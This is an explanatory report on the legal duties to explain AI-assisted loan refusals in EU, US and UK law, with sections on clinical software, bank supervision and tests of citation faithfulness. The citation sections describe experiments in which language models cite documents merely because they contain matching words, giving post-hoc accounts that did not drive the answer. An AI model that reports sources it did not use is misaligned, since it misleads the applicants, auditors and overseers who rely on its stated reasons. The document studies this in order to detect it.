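An applicant has to ask for an explanation under Article 15 of the GDPR. Article 12 then gives the lender one month to respond, with up to two more for complex or numerous requests. Articles 13 and 14 also require the lender to provide information about the logic of automated decisions without a request, usually when it collects the data or soon afterwards. The lender has not yet made a decision then, so it can only describe the system in general terms, which cannot replace an explanation of the refusal.

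The CJEU accepted that trade secrets and other people's personal data can limit what an applicant sees. But a lender that considers information protected must give it to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the competing interests and decides how much the applicant receives. Austria had a provision that generally excluded access whenever it would compromise a trade secret. The CJEU ruled that the GDPR does not allow this, because a country cannot fix the outcome in advance when the law requires case-by-case balancing. The applicant should still receive some information after the balancing.

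It is unclear whether a lender must send the protected material to the authority on its own initiative or only after the applicant complains. Recent-ECL also notes that consumers still have no direct right to learn how agencies weight their data. That seems right for exact weights that an authority agrees to protect, but the agency still has to explain in plain language how it used the data, which it can usually do without revealing a formula.

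### When an officer really does decide

If the loan officer examines every file and often disagrees with the assistant, Article 22 probably does not apply, but the applicant may have rights under two newer EU laws.

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act gives people a right to an explanation when an organisation makes a decision "on the basis of" the output of certain high-risk AI systems, so the right applies even if a human makes the decision. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. They can then ask the organisation for clear and meaningful explanations of the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision.

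The right covers only systems listed in Annex III of the Act, except those listed for critical infrastructure. Annex III includes systems that assess people's creditworthiness and many used in education, recruitment and policing. It generally does not include AI in medical devices, which the Act regulates through a different annex. A patient whose doctor used AI to read a scan would therefore usually have no claim under Article 86. The article also does not apply where other EU law already provides the right, so an applicant with a claim under the GDPR would rely on that instead.

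Its starting date is uncertain. Most of the Act was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU then amended it through an Omnibus on AI. Digital Watch's *Council compromise text advances EU AI Act changes* reports that member states' representatives confirmed the agreed text on 13 May 2026. The amendment postpones the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for those in Annex III and 2 August 2028 for the rest.

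Article 86 is in a different chapter from the main duties for high-risk systems, which suggests that it has applied since August 2026. A lender could argue that the right depends on the rules classifying systems as high-risk and so cannot apply before they do. A lender that wants to avoid this dispute should be ready to answer requests now.

The EU's 2023 Consumer Credit Directive fits the 10,000-euro loan better. Recent-ECL points to Article 18, which covers creditworthiness assessments. If an assessment involves automated processing, the consumer can ask the lender for a clear and comprehensible explanation, including the logic and risks of the processing and its effect on the decision. Because the assessment only has to involve automated processing, the applicant has this right even if an officer makes the decision. Member states must apply the directive from 20 November 2026 through their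 own laws, which may differ in detail.

### The reasons a US lender must give

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires US creditors to give reasons when they take "adverse action", which includes refusing credit, whether a person or a machine made the decision. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) is responsible for Regulation B, which sets out the details.

The lender has 30 days from receiving a complete application to notify the applicant. The lender can either include its reasons in the notice or tell the applicant that they have a right to them (Federal Reserve Board, 2011). An applicant who receives only the notice of that right has 60 days to ask for the reasons, and the lender then has 30 days to answer.

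The reasons a lender gives must be specific and must include the principal ones. America's Credit Unions' *Adverse Action... What's the Reason?* quotes Regulation B, under which a lender cannot just cite its "internal standards or policies" or tell the applicant that they failed to reach a qualifying score. A letter that gives only a risk score of 61 and a limit of 60 would therefore break the rule.

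The CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, the official commentary on these notices, adds several requirements:

- The reasons must accurately describe factors that the lender actually considered or scored.
- The lender cannot leave out a principal reason, even if the applicant may not see its connection with creditworthiness. The example is "age of automobile".
- If one factor led to automatic refusal, such as a bankruptcy, the lender must name it.
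- Telling the applicant that the lender used a credit report is not enough. If the report showed missed payments and the lender refused for that reason, it must name the missed payments.

The law sets no fixed number of reasons, but the commentary advises that more than four are unlikely to help. It also allows several methods of choosing them, including comparing the applicant's score on each factor with the average for people who only just passed.

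The duty is much narrower than the European one in another respect, because a lender need not describe how or why a factor counted against the applicant. For example, it can give "length of residence" as a reason without adding that the period was too short. It can therefore keep its formula, weights and cut-off points private and has little need to claim a trade secret. But it can't withhold a principal reason by calling it confidential.

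The commentary has separate rules for lenders that combine automated scoring with human judgement. If the score leads to refusal, the reasons must come from the factors scored. If the application passes scoring and a person then refuses it, the reasons must come from what that person reviewed. If a borderline application fails after both stages, the lender must give reasons from both. These rules do not fit our lender neatly, because its assistant may recommend a result without scoring anything. If the officer adopts a recommendation that depended on the overdrafts, the safest reading is that the lender considered the overdrafts, even if the officer never looked at them. Otherwise the lender could avoid naming its real reasons by having someone sign without reading the file.

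### What changed in the US in 2025 and 2026

The CFPB issued two circulars applying these duties to AI, but neither remains in force. The first, *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022), covered credit decisions that use complex algorithms. In response, an article on JD Supra advised lenders to understand their models well enough to give accurate reasons, and warned that using another company's model would not excuse them.

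The second, the CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023–03* (2024), dealt with the checklist of reasons in Regulation B's sample forms. Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *CFPB Calls for Increased Specificity and Accuracy on Reasons for Credit Denials* (2023) summarised it as meaning that lenders using AI often cannot rely on the checklist. The CFPB withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025, according to its *Withdrawn Guidance*.

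The withdrawal did not change Regulation B or the commentary, and neither has an exception for complex models. A lender that can't find out why its assistant recommended refusal still has to give accurate reasons. It is less certain how strictly the CFPB would now treat a lender that ticks the nearest box on a form. The CFPB still accepts "proper use" of its sample forms as meeting the duty to state reasons. The sample reasons include length of employment but not overdrafts. A lender that refused because of overdrafts would give the applicant a false reason by ticking "length of employment", so it should write the real reason in the space for other reasons.

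The 21 July 2026 changes to Regulation B do not alter the duty to give reasons. Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* lists three changes: the rule removes the "effects test", narrows the ban on discouraging applicants and restricts special credit programmes for disadvantaged groups.

Losing the effects test could make those reasons less useful, though. Under that test, an applicant could challenge a neutral-looking factor that worked against a protected group. Suppose an applicant learns that a lender's assistant marked them down for imperfect English, as a language model did in the loan test described earlier. Without the effects test, they might still argue that the lender used language to discriminate deliberately, but it would be harder to object to the effect alone. The National Consumer Law Center's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections Regulation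 B* describes the bureau as "asserting" that the Act does not cover such effects. Courts may disagree with the bureau.

### Where UK and state rules differ

The UK kept the GDPR after leaving the EU but has since replaced its version of Article 22. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, whose provisions on automated decisions took effect in February 2026, lets lenders automate significant decisions more freely unless they use sensitive data such as health records. Lenders must still inform people about such decisions and let them comment, obtain human intervention and contest the result. The UK law also treats a decision as solely automated if no human had "meaningful involvement" in it, so an officer's routine signature would not exempt the refusal from the rules. *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* does not bind UK courts, but they may consider it.

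Minnesota's consumer privacy law, in force since July 2025, entitles people to more information than federal credit law does about what they could change. People can question the result of certain automated profiling and learn the reason for it. Where feasible, the organisation must also tell them what they could have done to get a different decision and what they could do in future. However, the law exempts banks and data covered by the federal financial privacy act, so it will rarely help with a bank loan. California's rules on automated decisions, which businesses must follow from January 2027, give people a right to information about the system's logic and the outcome, but the state's privacy law also excludes data covered by that federal act.

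### The policy sentence under EU and US law

Suppose the lender copied the highlighted sentence, "Applicants must have stable income", into its refusal letter and added nothing else. The table assumes that Article 22 covers the refusal in the EU.

| Question | EU data protection law | US credit law |
|---|---|---|
| Is the sentence enough? | No. It does not tell the applicant which of their data the assistant used. | No. A lender cannot just cite its internal policies. |
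| Must the stated reason be the real one? | Yes. The lender must explain what it "actually applied". | Yes. The lender must name factors it "actually considered or scored". |
| Would "overdrawn in five of the last six months" be enough? | Unsettled. It identifies the data but may not sufficiently explain how they led to refusal. | Probably, if this was the only principal reason. |
| Must the lender say what would have changed the result? | Not necessarily. The CJEU suggested it as one way to explain a decision. | No. |

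The answers to the first two questions are settled law, though how EU courts will apply them to language models is not. In the US, a notice that named the applicant's irregular income would probably comply if that really was the principal reason. A lender might argue that the policy sentence already does this by implying unstable income, but it leaves the applicant to guess how they failed to meet the policy.

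The sentence is worse if the assistant came up with the reason after the decision, because the letter then gives the applicant a reason the lender did not use. Such a letter would fall short of the law in both places even if the applicant's income was also unstable.

The sample letter from the previous section is much better. It should satisfy a US lender's duty if the overdrafts were the only principal reason, and its counterfactual follows the method the CJEU suggested. Its weakness is in the last sentence, where the lender admits that it tested only two factors and that others may have mattered. Admitting this does not excuse the lender from finding out. If the size of the loan was also a principal reason, the US notice would be incomplete, and the EU explanation would omit part of what the lender actually applied.

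## What banks, clinicians and business buyers need to be told

A lender can write an accurate refusal letter only if its staff can find out what the assistant did. The applicant wants the reasons for one refusal, but the loan officer also has to judge the next recommendation, an auditor has to judge thousands of them together, and a manager has to decide whether to buy the software.

In *Managing explanations* (2025), a Bank for International Settlements paper on AI in finance, Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues distinguish local explanations, which identify the inputs that drove one output, from global explanations, which describe how a model behaves overall. They think customers mostly need the local kind, while developers, validators and regulators mostly need the global kind. The loan officer needs some of both, to know which facts led to this recommendation and whether the assistant tends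 to make mistakes about people who have just changed jobs.

### What a clinician must be able to review

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has set out in some detail what a professional user needs, because the answer helps decide which software it regulates. A 2016 law, the 21st Century Cures Act, takes some decision-support software out of the legal definition of a medical device. The software has to meet four criteria:

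- It does not process or analyse medical images, or signals such as heart traces.
- It works with medical information, such as patient records and clinical studies.
- It supports a health professional's decisions without replacing their judgement.
- It enables the professional to review the basis of its recommendations independently, so that they do not rely primarily on those recommendations.

Software that advises patients directly does not qualify. The current guidance, the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), dates from 29 January 2026. It isn't binding, and developers may meet the fourth criterion in other ways, but the FDA recommends that they tell the clinician:

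- what the software is for, and for which clinicians and patients
- which patient information it needs, why that information matters and how good the data must be
- how it arrives at recommendations, and what data and studies the developer used to build and test it
- the relevant facts about this patient, including any missing, corrupted or unexpected data.

Citations to medical literature cover only part of this list, as two of the FDA's hypothetical examples show. One program ranks treatments for depression using a database of clinical studies and shows the clinician which facts it took from the patient's record. It still fails the fourth criterion because the clinician can't read the full study reports and the program does not identify the studies that best match the patient's diagnosis and demographics.

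The other program suggests follow-up after a mammogram. Its developer trained it on 100,000 cases from ten clinical sites and publishes a summary of its performance. The FDA objects that the clinician cannot tell what the program takes from the patient's record or the radiologist's report. The developer also gives too little detail about its data, such as breast density and ethnicity, for the clinician to judge whether the results apply to their patients. The clinician also doesn't learn "the key variables that influenced the recommendations". To provide those, the developer would have to explain the decision, which a quotation from a medical journal can't do.

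One program for end-stage kidney disease gives a satisfactory explanation. It names the practice guidelines it applies, describes how the patient's details match the criteria in those guidelines, and indicates whether any expected information was missing. A lender could use the same format by showing a loan officer the income rule its AI assistant applied, the applicant's four months in a new job that the assistant matched to the rule, and a note that one bank statement was unreadable.

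The FDA's guidance has a gap concerning language models. If a program applies a guideline's criteria, showing how the patient matches them also shows how the program reached its recommendation. But a language model could choose a treatment for some other reason and then write an equally neat account of how the patient matches the criteria. The FDA suggests that some developers may need usability testing, but that would show whether clinicians understand the stated basis, not whether the model used it. The law firm Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) lists AI among the subjects the guidance does not address, although the FDA does mention AI techniques in passing.

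The FDA also considers that software for urgent decisions can't meet the fourth criterion, because the clinician is unlikely to have time to review the software's reasons. It adds that urgency increases automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on an automated suggestion. Software that raises an alarm for sepsis is therefore a device, however well it displays its reasons. Covington points out that the FDA still hasn't clarified which decisions count as time-critical.

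Software that fails a criterion is still legal, but it remains a device that the FDA can regulate. This seems sensible, because clinicians who can check the basis of a recommendation provide some of the protection themselves, and when they can't, the regulator has more reason to examine the software. It also accommodates the accuracy-first view, since an opaque program can still reach patients as a regulated device. Experiments can test whether clinicians decide better when they can see the basis of a recommendation.

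### What US bank regulators ask

Bank regulators approach explanations through model risk, the risk of financial harm from decisions based on a model's output. On 17 April 2026 the three main federal bank regulators replaced guidance from 2011. The new text, the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, covers explainability only briefly. It recommends checking that a model's design is sound, and notes that for some models, "interpretability measures" or comparisons with other models may be more practical than studying the model's theory.

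The regulators also want "effective challenge", meaning critical analysis by experts who are independent of the developers and have enough standing to get changes made. An expert who could see only the highlighted policy sentence could challenge the policy, but not how the model reached its decision.

But this guidance would not cover our lender's assistant, because the regulators left out generative AI, which includes language models, and agentic AI, which can take actions with little supervision. They expect the guidance to matter mostly to banks with over $30 billion in assets, and they will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it. In its 2026 bulletin *Model Risk Management*, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, also withdrew a handbook for examiners. According to Pérez-Cruz and colleagues, that handbook had called for a judgement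 on whether a hard-to-evaluate model was explainable enough for its use. US model-risk guidance therefore sets lower expectations for explainability than it did in 2021.

The Federal Reserve and its partners still expect banks to use their own risk management to set controls for tools outside the guidance. They can act against unsafe practices or violations of law, so a bank would be unwise to assume it can use these tools without controls. Credit law also requires lenders to give accurate reasons for refusing credit, whatever they used to reach the decision.

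The OCC partly filled the gap on 4 November 2026 with a framework for its examiners on generative and agentic AI, which it calls "super intelligence". The framework creates no new requirements for banks. National Law Review's *OCC's New AI Supervisory Framework* (2026) describes its 16 components, covering purpose, risk, control, oversight, resilience and assurance. One practical point the article draws from them is that banks should keep records "sufficient to reconstruct significant AI actions". National Law Review's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Banks' Use of "Super Intelligence"* (2026) explains that examiners should not treat AI as a separate category of risk, so a bad refusal would count as a credit or compliance problem like any other.

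*Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say* (Khaleej Times, 2026), a Reuters report, cites unnamed sources who said US regulators also want to know whether banks can track and audit the decisions of AI agents. The regulators declined to comment. State agencies supervise about 79% of US banks, and *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026) reports that their umbrella group has published questions, document lists and risk tiers for examiners.

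Much of this concerns control rather than explanation. A bank could log everything its assistant did, show that it can be switched off, and still not know why it recommended refusing a loan.

### When nobody can fully explain the model

Pérez-Cruz and colleagues compared guidelines on model risk from Canada, Japan, the United Arab Emirates, the UK and the US. The US has since replaced its guidelines. Only a couple mentioned explainability by name, but many implicitly required it, for instance by expecting senior managers to understand the models their firm uses. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues find it ironic that firms must apply the rules most strictly to their riskiest models, when a model is likely to get a high risk rating partly because nobody can explain it.

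Such rules are especially hard to apply to language models. These models pick each word partly at random, so the same application could get a different answer on a second run. A firm that buys one may never learn how the developer trained it. Tools for explaining complex models exist, but Pérez-Cruz and colleagues warn that their results can be inaccurate, change sharply after small changes to the input, and mislead while looking plausible.

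Regulators have responded differently to models that are hard to understand, most visibly those that a bank buys from someone else. The Emirati central bank considers such a model unfit for purpose if the bank does not fully understand it, a standard that hardly any language model could meet. Japan's regulator accepts that validators may have to work with the best information available. The International Association of Insurance Supervisors suggests that insurers consider simpler models where the risks are high or the explanation tools are weak.

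Pérez-Cruz and colleagues propose a compromise, which is their own view and not an official standard. A regulator could allow a model that falls somewhat short on explainability if it performs "unambiguously and significantly better" than simpler ones. In return, the firm would accept safeguards such as:

- frequent tests of whether the model gives stable results
- continuous monitoring of its outputs
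- stronger controls on data, and human oversight
- an automatic cut-off for extreme situations.

This could work well for fraud alerts, since an investigator can check each one and the bank soon learns how many were right. It is less convincing for loans, because a lender can't easily prove that its refusals were accurate. The safeguards also miss some problems; for example, an assistant that marked down every applicant with imperfect English would be perfectly stable. Human oversight cannot make up for a missing explanation if the officer sees only a recommendation and a highlighted sentence.

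The paper concludes that poor explainability may confine language models to low-risk activities. That seems right for loan refusals, unless the lender can establish the assistant's reasons by testing it.

### What the EU AI Act requires of high-risk systems

The EU's AI Act divides duties between the provider, which develops a system or has it developed, and the deployer, which uses it. Under Article 13, providers must make high-risk systems transparent enough for deployers to interpret the output and use it appropriately. The instructions for use must cover, among other things:

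- the system's purpose, its accuracy and the known circumstances in which it could cause harm
- where applicable, its technical ability to provide information relevant to explaining its output
- where appropriate, how it performs for particular groups of people
- the measures for human oversight, and how to collect and interpret its logs.

The words "where applicable" weaken the item on explanation. A provider whose product cannot explain its output could argue that it has nothing to describe. The provider would still have to show that deployers can interpret the output, which is hard to do for a loan recommendation with a source passage alone.

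Article 14 requires the provider to design the system so that the people who oversee it can understand its capabilities and limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret its output correctly, override it, and stop it. These abilities depend on one another. An officer who can reject a recommendation but has no information about what produced it can override the assistant only by guessing or by redoing the whole assessment.

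The EU has postponed the duties in both articles to 2 December 2027 for credit assessment and the other uses in Annex III, and to 2 August 2028 for the remaining high-risk systems, such as AI in many medical devices. A lender should also check whether it counts as the provider. If it builds its own assistant, or adapts a general-purpose chatbot to assess creditworthiness, it probably does and will have to meet these design duties itself.

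### The record of a decision

Suppose the applicant complains five months after the refusal. By then the lender has revised its policy and the vendor has updated the model. If the lender runs the file through the assistant again, it may get a different recommendation, for different reasons. To investigate the original refusal, the lender needs a record it made at the time.

| What to keep | Why someone will need it |
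|---|---|
| The applicant's data, exactly as the assistant received them | To find errors, such as overdrafts that were the bank's mistake |
| The instructions, the model version and its settings | To run the same system again |
| Every document the search retrieved, with its version | To see what else the assistant had in its prompt besides the highlighted sentence |
| The full output, including the highlighted passage | To compare it with the reasons in the refusal letter |
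| The officer's decision, and the reason for any override | To show whether the officer really decided |

This record contains everything the assistant received but doesn't show which parts mattered, so it doesn't explain the decision on its own. It makes an explanation possible because the lender can use it to rerun the same model with one fact changed. If the model is a language model that answers partly at random, one rerun isn't enough, and the lender should run both versions several times and count the refusals for each.

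The person handling the complaint needs access to the record and the authority to correct it. If two of the five overdrafts were the bank's error, that person should be able to fix the data, rerun the case and send it to an officer who did not make the original decision.

Under the Federal Reserve guidance, internal auditors judge whether a bank's controls are rigorous and effective, generally without repeating the validators' work. For the loan assistant, an auditor could take a sample of refusals and check that the reasons in each letter match the results of the lender's tests. The auditor should also look at how often officers override the assistant. A low rate could mean that the recommendations are good or that nobody reads them. To help tell which, the auditor could add a few test files with obvious mistakes and see whether officers catch them.

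### What to ask before buying

Pérez-Cruz and colleagues cite a 2024 survey by the Bank of England and the UK's Financial Conduct Authority in which half of the firms said they only partly understood their AI technologies, because they relied on models from other companies. Vendors may also decline to explain how a model works, saying that the information is proprietary.

The US regulators accept that a bank may not receive a vendor's code or data, but they still consider it sound practice for the bank to understand the design, development data and performance of a model it buys. A buyer has the most influence before signing. PYMNTS's *OCC Brings Agentic AI Into Bank Examinations* (2026) reports advice from the law firm Polsinelli, which warns that a vendor can switch the underlying model under an old contract. The firm recommends finding out which models and providers a product depends on,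 and having the contract cover audit rights, notice of material changes and cooperation with investigations.

Buyers of a system that makes recommendations about people should also ask for access to old model versions, or at least to stored test results, for as long as people can complain. They should ask for a demonstration on their own cases too, because a sales demonstration with a citation beside every answer shows only that the product can produce citations. In the demonstration they ask for, the vendor should change one fact at a time and remove the highlighted passage to see what happens to the recommendation.

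### Who needs which evidence

| Audience | Question | Evidence that answers it | Is a source passage enough? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affected person | Why did you refuse me, and what can I dispute or change? | The facts that led to the refusal, and ideally a change that would have reversed it | No. It quotes a rule that applies to everyone. |
| Professional user | Should I follow this recommendation? | The facts the system used, any missing data, and how reliable it is for similar cases | For looking up a fact, often. For a judgement about a person, no. |
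| Auditor | Did the organisation follow its procedures, and were the reasons it gave the real ones? | Decision records, repeat runs with altered facts, and overrides | No. It is one item in the record. |
| Supervisor | Does the organisation understand and control this system well enough for the way it uses it? | Validation and monitoring results, known limits, and proof that staff can stop the system | No. It concerns a single output. |

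## Checking whether a cited passage supports the answer and influenced it

A buyer at a demonstration or an auditor reviewing refusals can check whether a cited passage supports a statement by comparing the two texts. To check whether the passage influenced the statement, they have to change the system's input and run it again.

### Scoring how well citations support an answer

To check an answer's citations, an evaluator splits the answer into individual claims, then reads each claim beside its cited passages and decides whether they support it. For large samples, researchers often use an entailment model, a program that predicts whether one text implies another.

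These judgements produce two scores. Citation recall is the share of statements fully supported by their citations. Citation precision is the share of citations that support the statement they accompany.

Suppose the lender's assistant recommends refusing the 10,000-euro loan in five statements with six citations:

| Statement | What it cites | Do the citations support it? | Correct citations |
|---|---|---|---|
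| Applicants must have stable income. | Lending policy | Yes | 1 of 1 |
| The applicant started this job four months ago. | Employment contract, payslip | Yes | 2 of 2 |
| The account was overdrawn in five of the last six months. | Bank statements, application form | Yes, because the bank statements are enough | 1 of 2 |
| Frequent overdrafts count as unstable income. | Lending policy | No | 0 of 1 |
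| The salary is too low for a loan of this size. | Nothing | No | None |

Three of the five statements have full support, so recall is 60%. Four of the six citations are correct, so precision is 67%. The uncited statement about salary lowers only recall, and the needless citation of the application form lowers only precision.

Neither score reflects how much a statement matters. Here the supported statements are a rule and two facts that nobody disputes, while the unsupported ones connect those facts to the refusal. A lender should therefore report which statements failed as well as the percentages.

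A set of citations can also have good precision and still be useless. Wallat and colleagues give the example of a user who asked how long the character Gabby was in a coma in *The Choice*. The model answered three months. It attached citations to the word "novel" and to the title, but not to "three months", the only part that answered the question.

### What can distort the scores

Some products attach citations to a few words instead of a whole sentence. In Wallat and colleagues' tests of Command-R+, a model that Cohere trained to give cited answers, half of the pieces of answer text with citations were no longer than about four tokens (words or parts of words). Someone judging a citation on the word "tallest" has to restore the full claim, that the emperor penguin is the tallest penguin in the world, and check the passage against that.

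Some statements need several passages together to support them. The earlier revenue growth figure, for example, needed one passage for each year. A program that checks passages one at a time would mark both citations as wrong.

Choi, Guo and colleagues (2026) warn in *CiteGuard* that a language model may be unreliable as the only judge of citations. They built a tool that retrieves relevant material before judging, and tested whether its choices matched the citations that human authors had used. It reached 68.1% accuracy, against 69.2% for people. The human score may be low partly because more than one source can suit the same sentence, and the tool did find valid alternatives. Before relying on an automated judge, a lender should have two people judge a sample separately and compare their answers with the software's.

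Many benchmarks check citations against an answer key, a list of the passages that count as right, instead of judging each passage. Yuan, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *One Fact, Many Places*, examined 200 questions from one such benchmark and found that in 28% of them, a passage missing from the key was enough to establish a required fact. A system that cited that passage would lose marks for a correct citation. When the researchers gave credit for these passages, Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell from 9th to 19th among 91 systems, and a version of Qwen2.5 with 14 billion parameters rose from 20th to 4th. A language model made the initial annotations, but two people who reviewed a sample mostly agreed. A buyer comparing products by benchmark rank should ask how the benchmark treats valid passages outside its key.

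### Citing while writing or citing afterwards

A system can insert citations as it writes, or finish the answer and then look for sources. Schreieder and colleagues reviewed 126 studies of systems that used outside evidence and found that the system retrieved it before writing the answer in 58% of them and searched for it afterwards in 18%.

Saxena, Padia and colleagues (2025), in *Generation-Time vs. Post-hoc Citation*, compared the two approaches on four datasets, using Llama-3.1-8B, a small language model from Meta, for all but one method. The table shows their results for simple retrieval, where the two approaches are most alike apart from timing. The combined score is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it is low if either is low. Recall here means the share of citations in an answer key that the system found, not the share of statements with support.

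| Dataset | Combined score, citing while writing | Combined score, citing afterwards | Coverage, citing while writing | Coverage, citing afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALCE (general questions) | 32% | 34% | 34% | 62% |
| LongBench-Cite (long documents) | 17% | 9% | 58% | 78% |
| REASONS (scientific papers) | 28% | 27% | 80% | 81% |
| FEVER (factual claims) | 77% | 67% | 70% | 75% |

Citing afterwards had higher coverage on every dataset, but a better combined score on only one. More elaborate methods produced larger differences. On FEVER, citing while writing reached a combined score of 94% with 27% coverage, and citing afterwards reached 77% with 74% coverage. On ALCE, citing afterwards scored higher on both measures.

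Saxena and colleagues also asked two experts from a university library to check samples of the answers. The sources backed every claim in 78% of answers with citations added afterwards and 69% of those with citations added during writing. The experts found invented sources, or sources outside the reference collection, in 37% of the first group and 41% of the second.

These results are a rough guide at best. Saxena and colleagues define coverage and recall in almost the same words, yet one method on ALCE had 32% recall and 75% coverage. A method without retrieval got the highest combined score on ALCE, 88%, although they conclude that retrieval matters most for good citations. None of these numbers is an error rate for a product on sale, so a lender has to measure its own assistant on its own documents.

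For most high-stakes uses, Saxena and colleagues recommend adding citations after the answer has been generated. That is reasonable if the aim is to give readers as many supporting sources as possible. But it is poor advice for explaining a loan refusal, because a search that starts after the AI has made its recommendation can't have influenced it. The lender could still use such a search to check whether sources support the AI's recommendation, provided it finds the reasons for that recommendation in another way.

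### What influence means and how to test for it

Wallat and colleagues call a citation faithful if the system retrieved the document and gave it to the model, and the document both supports the claim and had a causal effect on it.

They derive two testable consequences. If a person alters the relevant information in the cited document, the model should either change its answer or reach the same answer from another source, such as a different document or its memory. If a person adds irrelevant documents, the citations should stay the same as long as the answer does.

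Their experiment tests the consequence about irrelevant documents. They suspected that a model might post-rationalize by citing whichever document contained matching words. So they put matching words in the wrong documents:

1. Command-R+ answered real questions that people had typed into a search engine, with five passages from Wikipedia in its prompt, and cited its sources.
2. The researchers took a short piece of text that the model had cited, such as "Carl Weathers" in an answer about who played Apollo Creed in *Rocky*.
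3. They added those words to a different document, such as an article about Richard Nixon's 1974 State of the Union address.
4. They asked the question again with the altered document in the prompt.
5. They checked whether the model now cited the altered document for the same piece of text.

In the *Rocky* case it did. It cited the article about Nixon's speech along with the two documents it had cited before.

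The model did not always repeat the original piece of text. The researchers discarded those cases, roughly a third of the total, because there was no longer a matching citation to compare. These were the results for the rest:

| Where the researchers added the words | Retained cases | Cases where the model cited the altered document |
|---|---|---|
| A random document | 936 | 116 (12%) |
| A relevant document that the model had not cited | 476 | 273 (57%) |
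| A document that the model had cited for something else | 525 | 290 (55%) |

### Why 57% is not the share of unfaithful citations

The paper's abstract states that up to 57% of citations lack faithfulness, and others have repeated the figure in that form. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) presents it as a finding about citations in "current attributed RAG systems". The experiment does not support that reading.

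The 57% is how often the model was misled when researchers placed its own words in a document where they did not belong. Ordinary prompts rarely contain such planted text, and the experiment did not measure how many of the model's original citations were unfaithful.

The figure also comes from the condition with the highest rate, which used relevant documents. With random documents, the rate was 12%. Relevant documents already discuss the question's subject, so the added words look less out of place in them.

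Command-R+ could also cite the altered document without dropping the right one. It cited about three documents for each piece of text on average, and in the *Rocky* example it kept both of its original citations, which may have been faithful from the start.

Finally, the altered document may sometimes have had a real influence. Wallat and colleagues checked this by giving the model only the altered document. It reproduced the original piece of text in 14–21% of cases, so the added words may have worked as a hint, although the model could also have already known the answer. When given the originally cited documents, it did so in only about 30–40% of cases. Small changes to a prompt can alter an answer, so every test of this kind is noisy.

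The true share of unfaithful citations could be lower or higher than 57%. The test detects a model that matches words, but it would miss one that answered from memory and then chose a document whose meaning matched the answer. The experiment does show that this model often cited documents because they contained the right words.

### The same test with a control

Khan and Bhuyan, whose Joker example appeared earlier, repeated the experiment with a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, and added a control. They measured how often the model cited a document with the added words and subtracted how often it cited the same document without them, since only the difference could be due to those words.

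The control matters most for documents that the model had already cited for something else. When the researchers counted a citation anywhere in the answer, the model cited these documents in 79–90% of cases after the change, compared with 100% in the control. The control rate was 100% because they had selected documents that the model already cited. Without the control, one could easily mistake the effect of this selection for a fault in the model. This result does not refute the 55% that Wallat and colleagues reported, since they looked only at citations for the same piece of text.

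For relevant documents that the model had not cited, the control was zero. The model cited the altered document in 14.0%, 9.1% and 14.8% of cases on three sets of questions about Wikipedia articles, but in only 2.9% on a set based on other web pages. The design may partly explain why these rates are much lower than 57%. Khan and Bhuyan allowed exactly one citation per sentence, so the model could cite the altered document only by dropping its original source. They also used a different model and kept cases that Wallat and colleagues would have discarded.

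They concede that citing the altered passage could also be interpreted as following instructions, because their prompt told the model to answer only from the passages and the altered passage did contain the words. They did not check by hand how often this interpretation was the better one.

They ran the same test on three search agents that other researchers had trained from this model by rewarding correct answers. None became detectably better at citing, and one became slightly worse on one dataset. The experiment could have missed an improvement of a few percentage points, and the agents did not do their own searching. Still, a vendor can't show that a new version's citations are more faithful just by showing that it answers more questions correctly.

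### Removing a passage to see what changes

The planting test is useful for comparing models, but a lender usually wants to know what influenced one recommendation. A removal test is better for that. The lender takes the stored record of the decision, deletes one item from the assistant's input, and runs the original and edited versions several times each.

*The Deterministic Horizon* writes the effect of a document *d* on an output *c* as a difference between two probabilities:

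effect = Pr(*c* when *d* is present) − Pr(*c* when *d* is removed)

With invented figures, the lender's test might look like this:

| What the assistant received | Refusals in 20 runs | Estimated effect on refusal |
|---|---|---|
| The original file | 19 | |
| The file without the highlighted policy sentence | 18 | 0.95 − 0.90 = 0.05 |
| The file without any sign of the overdrafts | 3 | 0.95 − 0.15 = 0.80 |

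The overdrafts had a large effect on the recommendation, since the fall from 19 to 3 is unlikely to be chance. The test found no clear effect from the sentence that the assistant highlighted, because the difference between 19 and 18 could easily be chance. A refusal letter that quoted only that sentence would give the applicant the wrong reason.

The lender should also run the original file another 20 times. If the second batch produced only 14 refusals, a small drop after a deletion would be weak evidence that the deleted text influenced the decision.

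The result can depend on how the lender removes information from the file. If the lender deletes the bank statements, the assistant may recommend refusal because the file is incomplete. Replacing the negative balances with small positive ones better isolates the effect of the overdrafts, as long as the rest of the file still makes sense.

In *CUE-R*, Jain and Vedam (2026) tested how removing, replacing or duplicating a passage affected models' answers to questions that usually require facts from two articles. Where possible, they chose a passage that the model reported using. Removing it reduced the share of correct answers from 58.5% to 28.5% for Qwen-3 8B, and from 69% to 48% for OpenAI's GPT-5.2. Replacing it with an unhelpful passage had a similar effect. Duplicating it hardly changed the share of correct answers, but sometimes changed which passages the model reported using.

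Without any documents, Qwen-3 8B still answered 22% of the questions correctly. A model can fall back on what it learned in training, so getting the same answer after removing a passage does not prove that the model ignored the passage when it was there. In the loan example, the model has probably read many times that lenders prefer stable income, and could apply that idea whether or not it was given the policy.

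A long file may contain hundreds of sentences, and nobody could test every combination of them. Even 30 sentences have over a billion possible combinations. *ContextCite* offers a shortcut that works on top of existing language models. It deletes random combinations of sentences, measures how likely the model still is to produce the original statement, and fits a simple formula to the results:

score = *b* + *w*₁*v*₁ + *w*₂*v*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*v*ₙ

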